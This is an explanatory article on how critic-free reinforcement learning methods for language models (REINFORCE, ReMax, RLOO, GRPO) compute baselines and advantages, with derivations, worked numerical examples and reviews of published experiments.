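# Baselines and advantage estimation in critic-free reinforcement learning for language models

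## What does a baseline do, and why train without a critic?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own responses, whereas ordinary training has it imitate text. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning last, after pretraining on a very large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

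Whether a response is well-rewarded depends on the policy's average reward on that prompt. A reward of 0.6 is good if the average is 0.2 and poor if it is 0.9. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, a number meant to estimate the expected reward on that prompt. The difference, called the advantage, sets the size and sign of the update. For years the standard source of the baseline was a critic, a second neural network that learns to predict expected reward. Critic-free methods such as RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ instead calculate the baseline from the rewards of sampled responses.

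### Where the reward comes from

For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, developers train a reward model on human judgements. People see several responses to the same prompt and rank them (typically four to nine, according to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*), and each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The reward model then learns scores $r$ that make those choices likely under the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

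$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model fits the human data equally well if we add 10 to its score for every response to a prompt. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that preferences determine a unique reward function only once someone fixes the score of a reference response. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, which substantially affects the noise in training.

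Mathematics and programming allow verifiable rewards. An automatic check compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. The expected reward on a prompt is then the success rate $p$, the probability that the current policy responds correctly. If $p = 0.9$, a correct response has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one an advantage of −0.9.

### The policy gradient

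A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one could treat every token as a separate decision. But in both settings the judgement applies to the finished response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that it is more appropriate to treat the whole response as a single action, with the prompt as the situation in which the policy takes it. The objective is then the average reward over prompts $x$ and sampled responses $y$, and for a single prompt its gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ works out as follows:

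$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y) &= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is called the score vector of the response, and moving the parameters a small step along it makes that response more probable. (This is unrelated to the score a reward model gives.) The last line is an average over the policy's own samples, so a training program can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each response's score vector by its reward, and averaging. The program never has to differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from a person, a test suite or anything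 else that returns a number.

This is the REINFORCE estimator from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), a paper about small networks of random units. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token receives the same weight. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the detour is reinforced too. Williams found the version for multi-step episodes especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all the steps.

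### Subtracting a baseline

Williams's rule had a baseline $b$ in it from the start, with $r - b$ in place of $r$. Take any $b$ that is independent of the sampled response, given the prompt. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \,\big] &= b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \\
&= b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) \\
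&= b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the first line, $b$ can move outside the sum because it is independent of the response. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that the baseline may depend on the prompt or on any quantity independent of the response it applies to. The rewards of other responses sampled separately for the same prompt meet this condition.

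The lemma shows that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The benefit of a baseline is that it reduces noise in the gradient estimate. A policy with only two possible responses, A and B, illustrates this. Let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability of A to $\sigma(\theta)$, and let $\theta = 0$, so that A and B are equally likely. The score vector then has one entry, +½ for A and −½ for B. Suppose a reward model gives A a reward of 11 and B a reward of 9. The table lists the gradient estimate from one sampled response under four baselines.

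| Baseline | Estimate if A comes up | Estimate if B comes up | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 10 (the expected reward) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | −44.5 | 45.5 | 0.5 | 2,025 |

The mean is 0.5 in every row, as the lemma requires. With no baseline, though, drawing B lowers $\theta$ and makes the worse response more probable, because its reward of 9 is positive. $\theta$ drifts the right way only because drawing A pushes it slightly harder in the other direction. Williams described learning in this case, where rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, as similar to a biased random walk that may settle permanently on the worse output. He noted that any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favor the better output.

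(A variance of exactly zero is peculiar to this example. Williams also noted that the variance-minimising baseline is in general a different quantity from the mean reward, and harder to estimate.)

### Bias and variance

Variance is scatter around the average, and more samples reduce it. Bias is an error in the average itself. For a gradient estimate $\hat g$ that averages $N$ independent samples, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error against the true gradient $g$ as

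$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{V}{N}$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single sample. In the example without a baseline, averaging 100 responses brings the variance down from 25 to 0.25. That is a standard deviation of 0.5, still as large as the gradient itself. So variance can be very expensive, but money does fix it. Bias stays the same however large $N$ becomes. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, called it the more pernicious of the two for this reason: a biased algorithm can fail to converge, or converge to a point that is not even a local optimum, with unlimited data.

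A biased advantage estimate and a biased gradient can each occur without the other. With a baseline of 12, the advantage estimates for A and B are −1 and −3, while the true advantages are +1 and −1. Both estimates are wrong by 2, but the expected gradient is still exact. If an algorithm instead uses each response's own reward as its baseline, every advantage estimate is zero. This matches the average of the true advantages over the two responses, but the gradient is also zero, so the policy learns nothing. The proof fails at its first line in this case because the baseline depends on the sampled response. Schulman and colleagues call advantage estimates that leave the expected gradient intact "$\gamma$-just", where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma$ to 1, in which case the term means that the gradient is unbiased.

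### What a critic does in PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to a language model, each token is an action and the text so far is the state $s_t$. The value $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward if the policy continues writing from that state. A token's advantage is how much choosing it changes the expected reward. PPO's critic is a network that predicts $V(s_t)$ at every position. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and target values computed from the observed rewards.

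Generalised advantage estimation, the subject of the 2015 paper, combines those predictions with the observed reward. Its building block is the change in the critic's prediction across one token, plus any reward $r_t$ received there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum effectively looks. Take a three-token response that ends with a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 1$. The critic predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.7 after the first token and 0.4 after the second, so the three values of $\delta$ are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. The advantages come out as:

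| $\lambda$ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the second token gets a negative weight in a correct response because the critic's prediction fell at that point. If the token was a mistake that the third token repaired, the negative weight provides useful information that a single reward at the end could not. If the prediction of 0.4 was wrong, the update suppresses a harmless token, and sampling more responses will not correct the error. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Its prediction depends only on earlier text, so the lemma applies to each token and, as Schulman and colleagues showed, the gradient stays unbiased however bad the critic is. The gradient does have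 more variance than at $\lambda = 0$.

This compromise is harder to strike for long responses. Wei and colleagues explain that for any fixed $\lambda$ below 1, the weight on the full observed outcome shrinks geometrically with the number of tokens still to come. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token's advantage gives that outcome a weight below $10^{-22}$. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's intermediate predictions, so the quality of those predictions matters most in long responses, where prediction is hardest.

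The critic also requires memory and computation. PPO with a reward model keeps up to four large networks in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy of the starting policy. (The training reward includes a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which discourages the policy from producing degenerate text that the reward model scores highly.) The critic is typically itself a language model that processes every generated sequence, and Choi and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimisation.

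### The clipped probability ratio

PPO's other main ingredient survives in many critic-free methods. Sampling is slow, so PPO takes several optimisation steps on each batch of responses, and after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote them. The algorithm tracks the mismatch through the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy, and maximises

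$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ often around 0.2. Say a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.30 at sampling time. Once its probability passes 0.36, the term goes flat and stops contributing to the gradient. For a negative advantage the same happens below 0.24. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the policy can still recover.

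Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio further. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses, it does not constrain the ratio itself, which can still pass the limit because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping seems to matter less for language models, at least when training stays close to the sampling policy. In preference training, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected under 5% of the loss on average and that switching it off made no meaningful difference.

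### From PPO to critic-free training

PPO became the standard algorithm for learning from human preferences through influential work between 2020 and 2022, including the training of OpenAI's instruction-following models. By 2023, researchers were looking for alternatives because PPO used a lot of memory and was hard to tune. Direct preference optimisation, published that year, dropped reinforcement learning and fitted the policy directly to the preference pairs. ReMax, also from 2023, kept reinforcement learning but replaced the critic with the reward of one additional response. GRPO, introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024, used the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline.

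Ahmadian and colleagues made the fullest early case against the critic in the same month. They argued that PPO guards against erratic gradients, which are mostly not a problem for language models. Earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on text came from models with random or weak starting points, whereas a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which makes its gradients far less erratic. They ran PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward it reached rose steadily with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the best setting, the critic only supplies a baseline, and the average reward of a few other responses can do the same without a network (RLOO uses this average). In their comparisons plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. However, the tasks were summarisation and chat, so the results are weak evidence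 about reasoning that runs to many thousands of tokens.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning ability came largely from GRPO with verifiable rewards. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community then largely abandoned critics. People said that training without a critic saved memory and was simpler, and that learned value estimates were unreliable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise lists the saved memory and the simpler advantage calculation as the benefits of REINFORCE-style methods. Papers on several critic-based methods have since reported strong results against GRPO, although Wei and colleagues note that most of those comparisons used a single batch size and a narrow set of tasks.

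## How do critic-free methods turn rewards into advantages?

A critic-free method computes advantages using only the rewards of sampled responses, so its designers have to choose which responses to sample and how to turn their rewards into advantages. As an example, a policy answers two mathematics prompts, A and B, eight times each, and an automatic check gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Two of the responses to prompt A and seven of the responses to prompt B are correct.

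With no baseline, each correct response gets a weight of 1 and each wrong response 0. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that plain REINFORCE therefore ignores wrong responses. It also gives a rare success on A the same weight as a routine success on B.

### A greedy response as the baseline

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, spend one additional response per prompt on the baseline. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, which produces a single fixed response $\bar y$ for each prompt. ReMax subtracts the reward of that response:

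$$\hat A = r(x, y) - r(x, \bar y), \qquad \bar y_t = \arg\max_{a}\, \pi_\theta(a \mid x, \bar y_{<t})$$

The greedy response depends on the prompt and the current parameters but not on the sampled response, so the baseline lemma applies and the gradient stays unbiased.

If the greedy response to A is wrong, the baseline is 0 and the weights are the same as with no baseline. If the greedy response to B is correct, the baseline is 1, so the seven correct responses get a weight of 0 and the wrong one gets −1. With verifiable rewards, the baseline is a very coarse estimate of the success rate because it can only be 0 or 1. Li and colleagues used reward models, whose scores are finer-grained.

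ReMax argues that a critic is useful when episodes are slow and the environment is random. A game of StarCraft II can take an hour and the effect of a move is uncertain, so a network that predicts the outcome saves a lot of time. By contrast, a language model with up to 7 billion parameters usually finishes a response within ten seconds, adding a token has a predictable effect, and the reward model gives only one score, at the end. It is therefore easy to estimate the expected reward by generating and scoring another response.

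Some baseline was still necessary. Li and colleagues saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 in one small batch with Llama-2-7B. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with plain REINFORCE, without a baseline, its gradients were much larger than with ReMax and it reached a lower reward. Typical rewards also differ between prompts, such as a request for a short story and a question about a capital city, so a running average over all past rewards is a poor baseline for many prompts.

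In each step, PPO generates one response and trains two networks, while ReMax generates two responses and trains one network. ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. On four 80-gigabyte GPUs, PPO fitted only if the optimiser's data was moved out of GPU memory, and one pass over 33,000 samples took 2.9 hours. ReMax took 1.8 hours without moving that data and 2.0 hours with it moved. The samples were 512 tokens long, and ReMax would compare less well with PPO on long reasoning, where generation takes up more of the time.

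The greedy baseline doesn't always reduce variance. Li and colleagues showed that, for a policy with only two possible responses, it reduces variance when the better response has a probability of at most one half, but can increase it when that response is much more likely than the other. Suppose the better response has reward 1 and probability 0.9, and the other has reward 0. In the one-parameter policy used earlier, the gradient estimate has a variance of 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0729 with the greedy one. Using the true expected reward of 0.9 as the baseline only lowers the variance to 0.0576. Li and colleagues considered this tolerable because developers don't want a policy to fully maximize its reward model's score.

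The main ReMax experiment divided 112,000 examples of helpful and harmless dialogue into 20% for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on example answers, 40% for training a reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 805 prompts. The ReMax model won 81.4% of its comparisons, the PPO model 78.3% and a model trained with direct preference optimisation 68.3%. With 805 prompts, the three-point gap between ReMax and PPO could easily be chance, so I would treat them as performing equally well, with ReMax using fewer computing resources.

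They also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with ReMax and a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Mistral's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 92.78% to 94.78% with 20,000 training prompts, but fell to 92.80% with 40,000. They attributed the drop to over-optimisation. They did not have the computing resources to tune PPO for this comparison.

### The other samples as the baseline

ReMax generates a greedy response but trains only on the sampled one. If the policy instead samples several responses to a prompt, each can contribute both to the gradient and to the baselines of the others. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) applied this idea in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Their network generated several tours of the same 20 cities, and they computed each tour's baseline from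 the other tours. They reported that this method needed less data to reach the same performance. The estimators they compared also included a greedy baseline from their earlier work on routing problems, four years before ReMax.

Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to language-model training under the name RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

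$$\hat A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

For a correct response on prompt A, one of the other seven responses is correct, so its advantage is $1 - 1/7 = 0.857$. A wrong response has two correct responses among the other seven, so its advantage is $0 - 2/7 = -0.286$. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred this baseline to a running average because it is recomputed at every step and specific to the prompt. They acknowledged that it takes more sampling time, since every prompt requires $G$ responses.

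Their experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and the same kind of dialogue data that Li and colleagues used, with two base models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with reference texts from the datasets. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
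| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Moving from a running average to RLOO with two samples added between 3.5 and 9.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the additional responses rather than from the better baseline, and we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. Going from two samples to four improved results in two columns and worsened them in one.

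I'm more sceptical of the 32-point lead over PPO in the last column. The PPO model's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. The PPO run seems to have gone wrong, so the lead is weak evidence about critics in general. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human judges.

Comparing RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on only the best of the sampled responses, is more informative about the value of a baseline. RLOO with two samples won 74.2%, 47.6% and 62.2% of its comparisons, while RAFT with four samples won 73.2%, 42.1% and 63.3%. RLOO did about as well with half the samples, plausibly because it also learns from the responses that RAFT discards.

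### The group mean and the group standard deviation

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, also samples a group. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, subtract the mean of the whole group, including the response being scored, and then divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

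On prompt A the mean is 0.25 and the centred rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. For rewards of 0 and 1 there is a shortcut. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the group is correct, then $\sigma = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ and, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues show, the two possible advantages are

$$\hat A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad \hat A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

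(Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation. With eight responses, that makes every advantage about 6% smaller.)

Besides the savings from dropping the critic, Shao and colleagues pointed out that a reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Reward models are also trained on comparisons between responses to the same question, so it seemed natural to compare their scores within such a group. These reasons support subtracting the group mean, but Shao and colleagues gave no separate reason for dividing by the group's standard deviation when they introduced the method.

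GRPO keeps PPO's clipped probability ratio and differs from RLOO in where it applies the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the penalty also enters the baseline. GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term, so it isn't part of the advantages. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, clipping and the placement of the penalty are the main practical differences between the two methods, and many reasoning projects have since switched the penalty off.

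For their main run, Shao and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They sampled 64 responses, each up to 1,024 tokens long, for each of about 144,000 questions. The rewards came from a reward model rather than directly from an automatic check. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark with no counterpart in the reinforcement-learning data.

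This run took only one optimisation step per batch of responses, so the probability ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect. The algorithm therefore amounted to REINFORCE with normalised advantages and a drift penalty.

Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection-sampling methods but not with PPO, so their results don't measure what a critic would have added. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed a method that samples from the current policy and reinforces all correct responses equally but doesn't penalize wrong ones. Shao and colleagues attributed GRPO's better performance to its positive and negative weights of different sizes.

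They also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over $K$ responses but not the chance that at least one of $K$ responses was correct. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, rather than improving its fundamental abilities.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later compared GRPO, ReMax and RLOO on the same task, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 general prompts with a reward model. GRPO and RLOO used groups of four responses per prompt. On a chat benchmark, GRPO scored 46.8, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. These gaps are much smaller than those in the original papers.

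### Why centring and leave-one-out agree

The group mean seems to break the rule that a baseline must be independent of the response it applies to, because it includes that response's own reward. The effect turns out to be very simple. The rewards in the group add up to $r_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline, so

$$\begin{aligned}
r_i - \mu &= r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} \\
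&= \frac{(G-1)\,r_i - (G-1)\,b_i}{G} \\
&= \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)
\end{aligned}$$

The centred reward equals the leave-one-out advantage times $(G-1)/G$, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends the group-mean version of RLOO because it is slightly easier to program, since all responses share one baseline.

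The factor is the same for every response, regardless of the rewards. It equals 0.5 for groups of two, 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.984 for groups of 64. A program that centres rewards in groups of eight therefore takes steps 12.5% shorter than one that uses leave-one-out baselines, and a learning rate 8/7 as large compensates exactly. If the loss includes a drift penalty, which doesn't shrink with the advantages, its coefficient must be multiplied by the factor too. If group sizes vary between prompts, the factor also varies, and no single learning rate corrects for it.

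In GRPO, it makes no difference whether the baseline includes the response's own reward. Leaving that reward out multiplies both the advantages and their standard deviation by $G/(G-1)$, so the factor cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. GRPO's advantages are therefore RLOO's advantages divided by their standard deviation.

### One advantage for every token

Like plain REINFORCE, ReMax, RLOO and the usual form of GRPO weight all tokens of a response equally. The group's contribution to the gradient, leaving out clipping and penalties, is

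$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

In the wrong response to prompt B, even the valid steps therefore get GRPO's −2.65.

This is less crude than it sounds when responses share text, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all eight responses to B open with the same sentence, the seven advantages of 0.38 and the one of −2.65 cancel on that sentence. If the wrong response then shares its next sentence with three of the correct ones, but not with the other four, the net weight on that sentence is $3 \times 0.378 - 2.646 = -1.51$, so the update makes it less likely. That is reasonable, because three of the four responses containing it were correct, compared with seven of eight in the whole group.

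Once a response has diverged from all the others, nothing in the group can tell its good tokens from its bad ones. In long reasoning this happens early, and the policy has to rely on averaging over many prompts and steps. (Some later methods reduce the noise by giving different tokens different baselines.)

The original GRPO loss also divides each response's sum by the response's length in tokens. A token in a 1,000-token response therefore has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 100-token response with the same advantage. The cancellation in shared openings is exact only if all responses have the same length. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

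Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO in which a separate reward model scored every reasoning step. They normalised these scores using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that ended at or after that token. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better than the one with a single score per response, but it requires a reward model that can score individual steps.

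### What the numbers make the policy do

The table lists the weight of each response to the two prompts. The ReMax row assumes that the greedy response is wrong on A and correct on B.

| Method | A: each of 2 correct | A: each of 6 wrong | B: each of 7 correct | B: the 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Centred rewards | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
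| RLOO | 0.857 | −0.286 | 0.143 | −1 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Without a baseline, the policy trains mostly on B. Seven responses to B contribute to the update at full weight, compared with two for A, although the policy already solves B most of the time and has more to learn from A.

ReMax reinforces the two successes on A and does not penalize the failures. On B, the successes earn no more reward than the greedy response, so ReMax only penalizes the one failure.

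Centring and RLOO use all 16 responses. On A, each success has three times the weight of each failure, so the policy moves strongly towards the two successful responses and slightly away from the six failed ones. On B, the single failure has seven times the weight of each success. The positive and negative weights sum to zero within each prompt. On A, for example, centring gives the two successes 0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. The update therefore shifts probability from the kind of response that failed to the kind that succeeded. RLOO moves the policy in the same direction, with steps one-seventh longer.

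GRPO preserves these ratios within each prompt but changes the balance between prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the centred rewards by 2.31 on A and by 3.02 on B. A smaller learning rate could offset an increase common to both prompts, but not the difference between them. The total upward weight on A is 1.71 times that on B with centred rewards but only 1.31 times with GRPO, so a larger share of GRPO's update goes to B, which the policy has nearly mastered. REINFORCE++ avoids this by dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch.

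If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, or all eight are wrong, every centred reward is zero. GRPO's formula then becomes zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the advantages zero. For a success rate $p$ and group size $G$, Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a uniform group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. If the policy's true success rate on B is 7/8, about 34% of its groups of eight will be uniform. Generating these groups takes as much compute as generating any others, but the policy learns nothing from them. The DAPO method discards them and samples other prompts to replace them.

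## In what sense is a per-prompt baseline biased?

Several papers call per-prompt baselines biased, in three different senses. First, a group mean includes the reward of the response it is applied to. Second, GRPO's normalised advantage differs on average from the true advantage. Third, in groups with both correct and incorrect responses, the only groups that contribute to the policy gradient, the group mean on average overestimates the expected reward on hard prompts and underestimates it on easy ones. All three claims are correct, but with rewards of 0 and 1, these errors change only the length of the expected gradient on a single prompt, not its direction. The change in length matters if some prompts' gradients are rescaled more than others'.

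### The response's own reward

Including the response's own reward in the baseline only rescales the gradient by $(G-1)/G$. The leave-one-out gradient has no such factor, and it is also nearly as precise as a gradient that uses a perfect critic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved this by rewriting it as an average over all pairs of responses in the group. If $s_i$ is the score vector of response $i$, then

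$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic. Each pair by itself gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. When we multiply out the brackets, $r_i s_i$ and $r_j s_j$ each average to the true gradient. The cross terms $r_i s_j$ and $r_j s_i$ average to zero, because the two responses are independent and a score vector averages to zero. Half the sum therefore averages to the true gradient, and so does the mean over all pairs.

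With rewards of 0 and 1, a pair contributes only if one response is correct and the other is wrong, and it moves the policy towards the correct response and away from the wrong one. A group of eight with two correct responses has 12 such pairs out of 28. The other 16 contribute zero but still count in the average.

The U-statistic form allowed Zhou and colleagues to split the estimate into the true gradient, the error a perfect critic would leave, and a small remainder. For one prompt, the expected squared error is

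$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{\mathrm{trace}(\Sigma_{\text{oracle}})}{G} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{G^2}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{oracle}}$ is the covariance of a single response's gradient estimate when the baseline is the true expected reward. The remainder comes from noise in the baseline. An average of $G-1$ rewards has a variance $1/(G-1)$ times that of one reward, so if the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward, the noise in the gradient increases by roughly that fraction. This is about 14% for groups of eight and 1.6% for groups of 64.

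The main analysis leaves out clipping, the drift penalty and division by the standard deviation. A supplement covers these. The main analysis also implies a best group size. For a fixed number of responses per step, larger groups give better baselines but cover fewer prompts, which increases the noise from the choice of prompts. Under some assumptions about how smoothly the expected reward depends on the parameters, the best group size does not depend on the length of training.

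### The proof in the REINFORCE++ paper

Hu and colleagues object to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and their appendix offers a proof that the resulting advantage is biased. They assume that the rewards on a prompt are its expected reward plus independent Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise $\epsilon_i$ is then the true advantage of response $i$, and GRPO's advantage is

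$$\hat A_i = \frac{\epsilon_i - \bar\epsilon}{D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (\epsilon_j - \bar\epsilon)^2}$$

They count this as unbiased only if $\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i \mid \epsilon_i] = \epsilon_i$, so that a response with a given true advantage receives exactly that advantage on average. The proof has four steps:

1. The numerator averages to $\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\epsilon_i$, because $\epsilon_i$ makes up a fraction $1/G$ of the group mean and the other responses' noise averages to zero.
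2. The denominator depends on $\epsilon_i$ too. Its expected square is $\frac{G-1}{G^2}\big[(G-1)\sigma^2 + \epsilon_i^2\big]$, so an unusually good or bad response widens the spread of its own group. A Taylor expansion then indicates that $\mathbb{E}[1/D \mid \epsilon_i]$ varies with $\epsilon_i$.
3. The noise of the other responses is symmetric around zero, so its contribution cancels even after the division. This leaves $\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i \mid \epsilon_i] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)\epsilon_i\, \mathbb{E}[1/D \mid \epsilon_i]$.
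4. For this to equal $\epsilon_i$ everywhere, $\mathbb{E}[1/D \mid \epsilon_i]$ would have to be the constant $G/(G-1)$, which contradicts step 2.

The conclusion is right, and it can be reached more quickly without a Taylor expansion. A normalised advantage cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight, while a Gaussian true advantage can be arbitrarily large, so the two can't match on average for every response.

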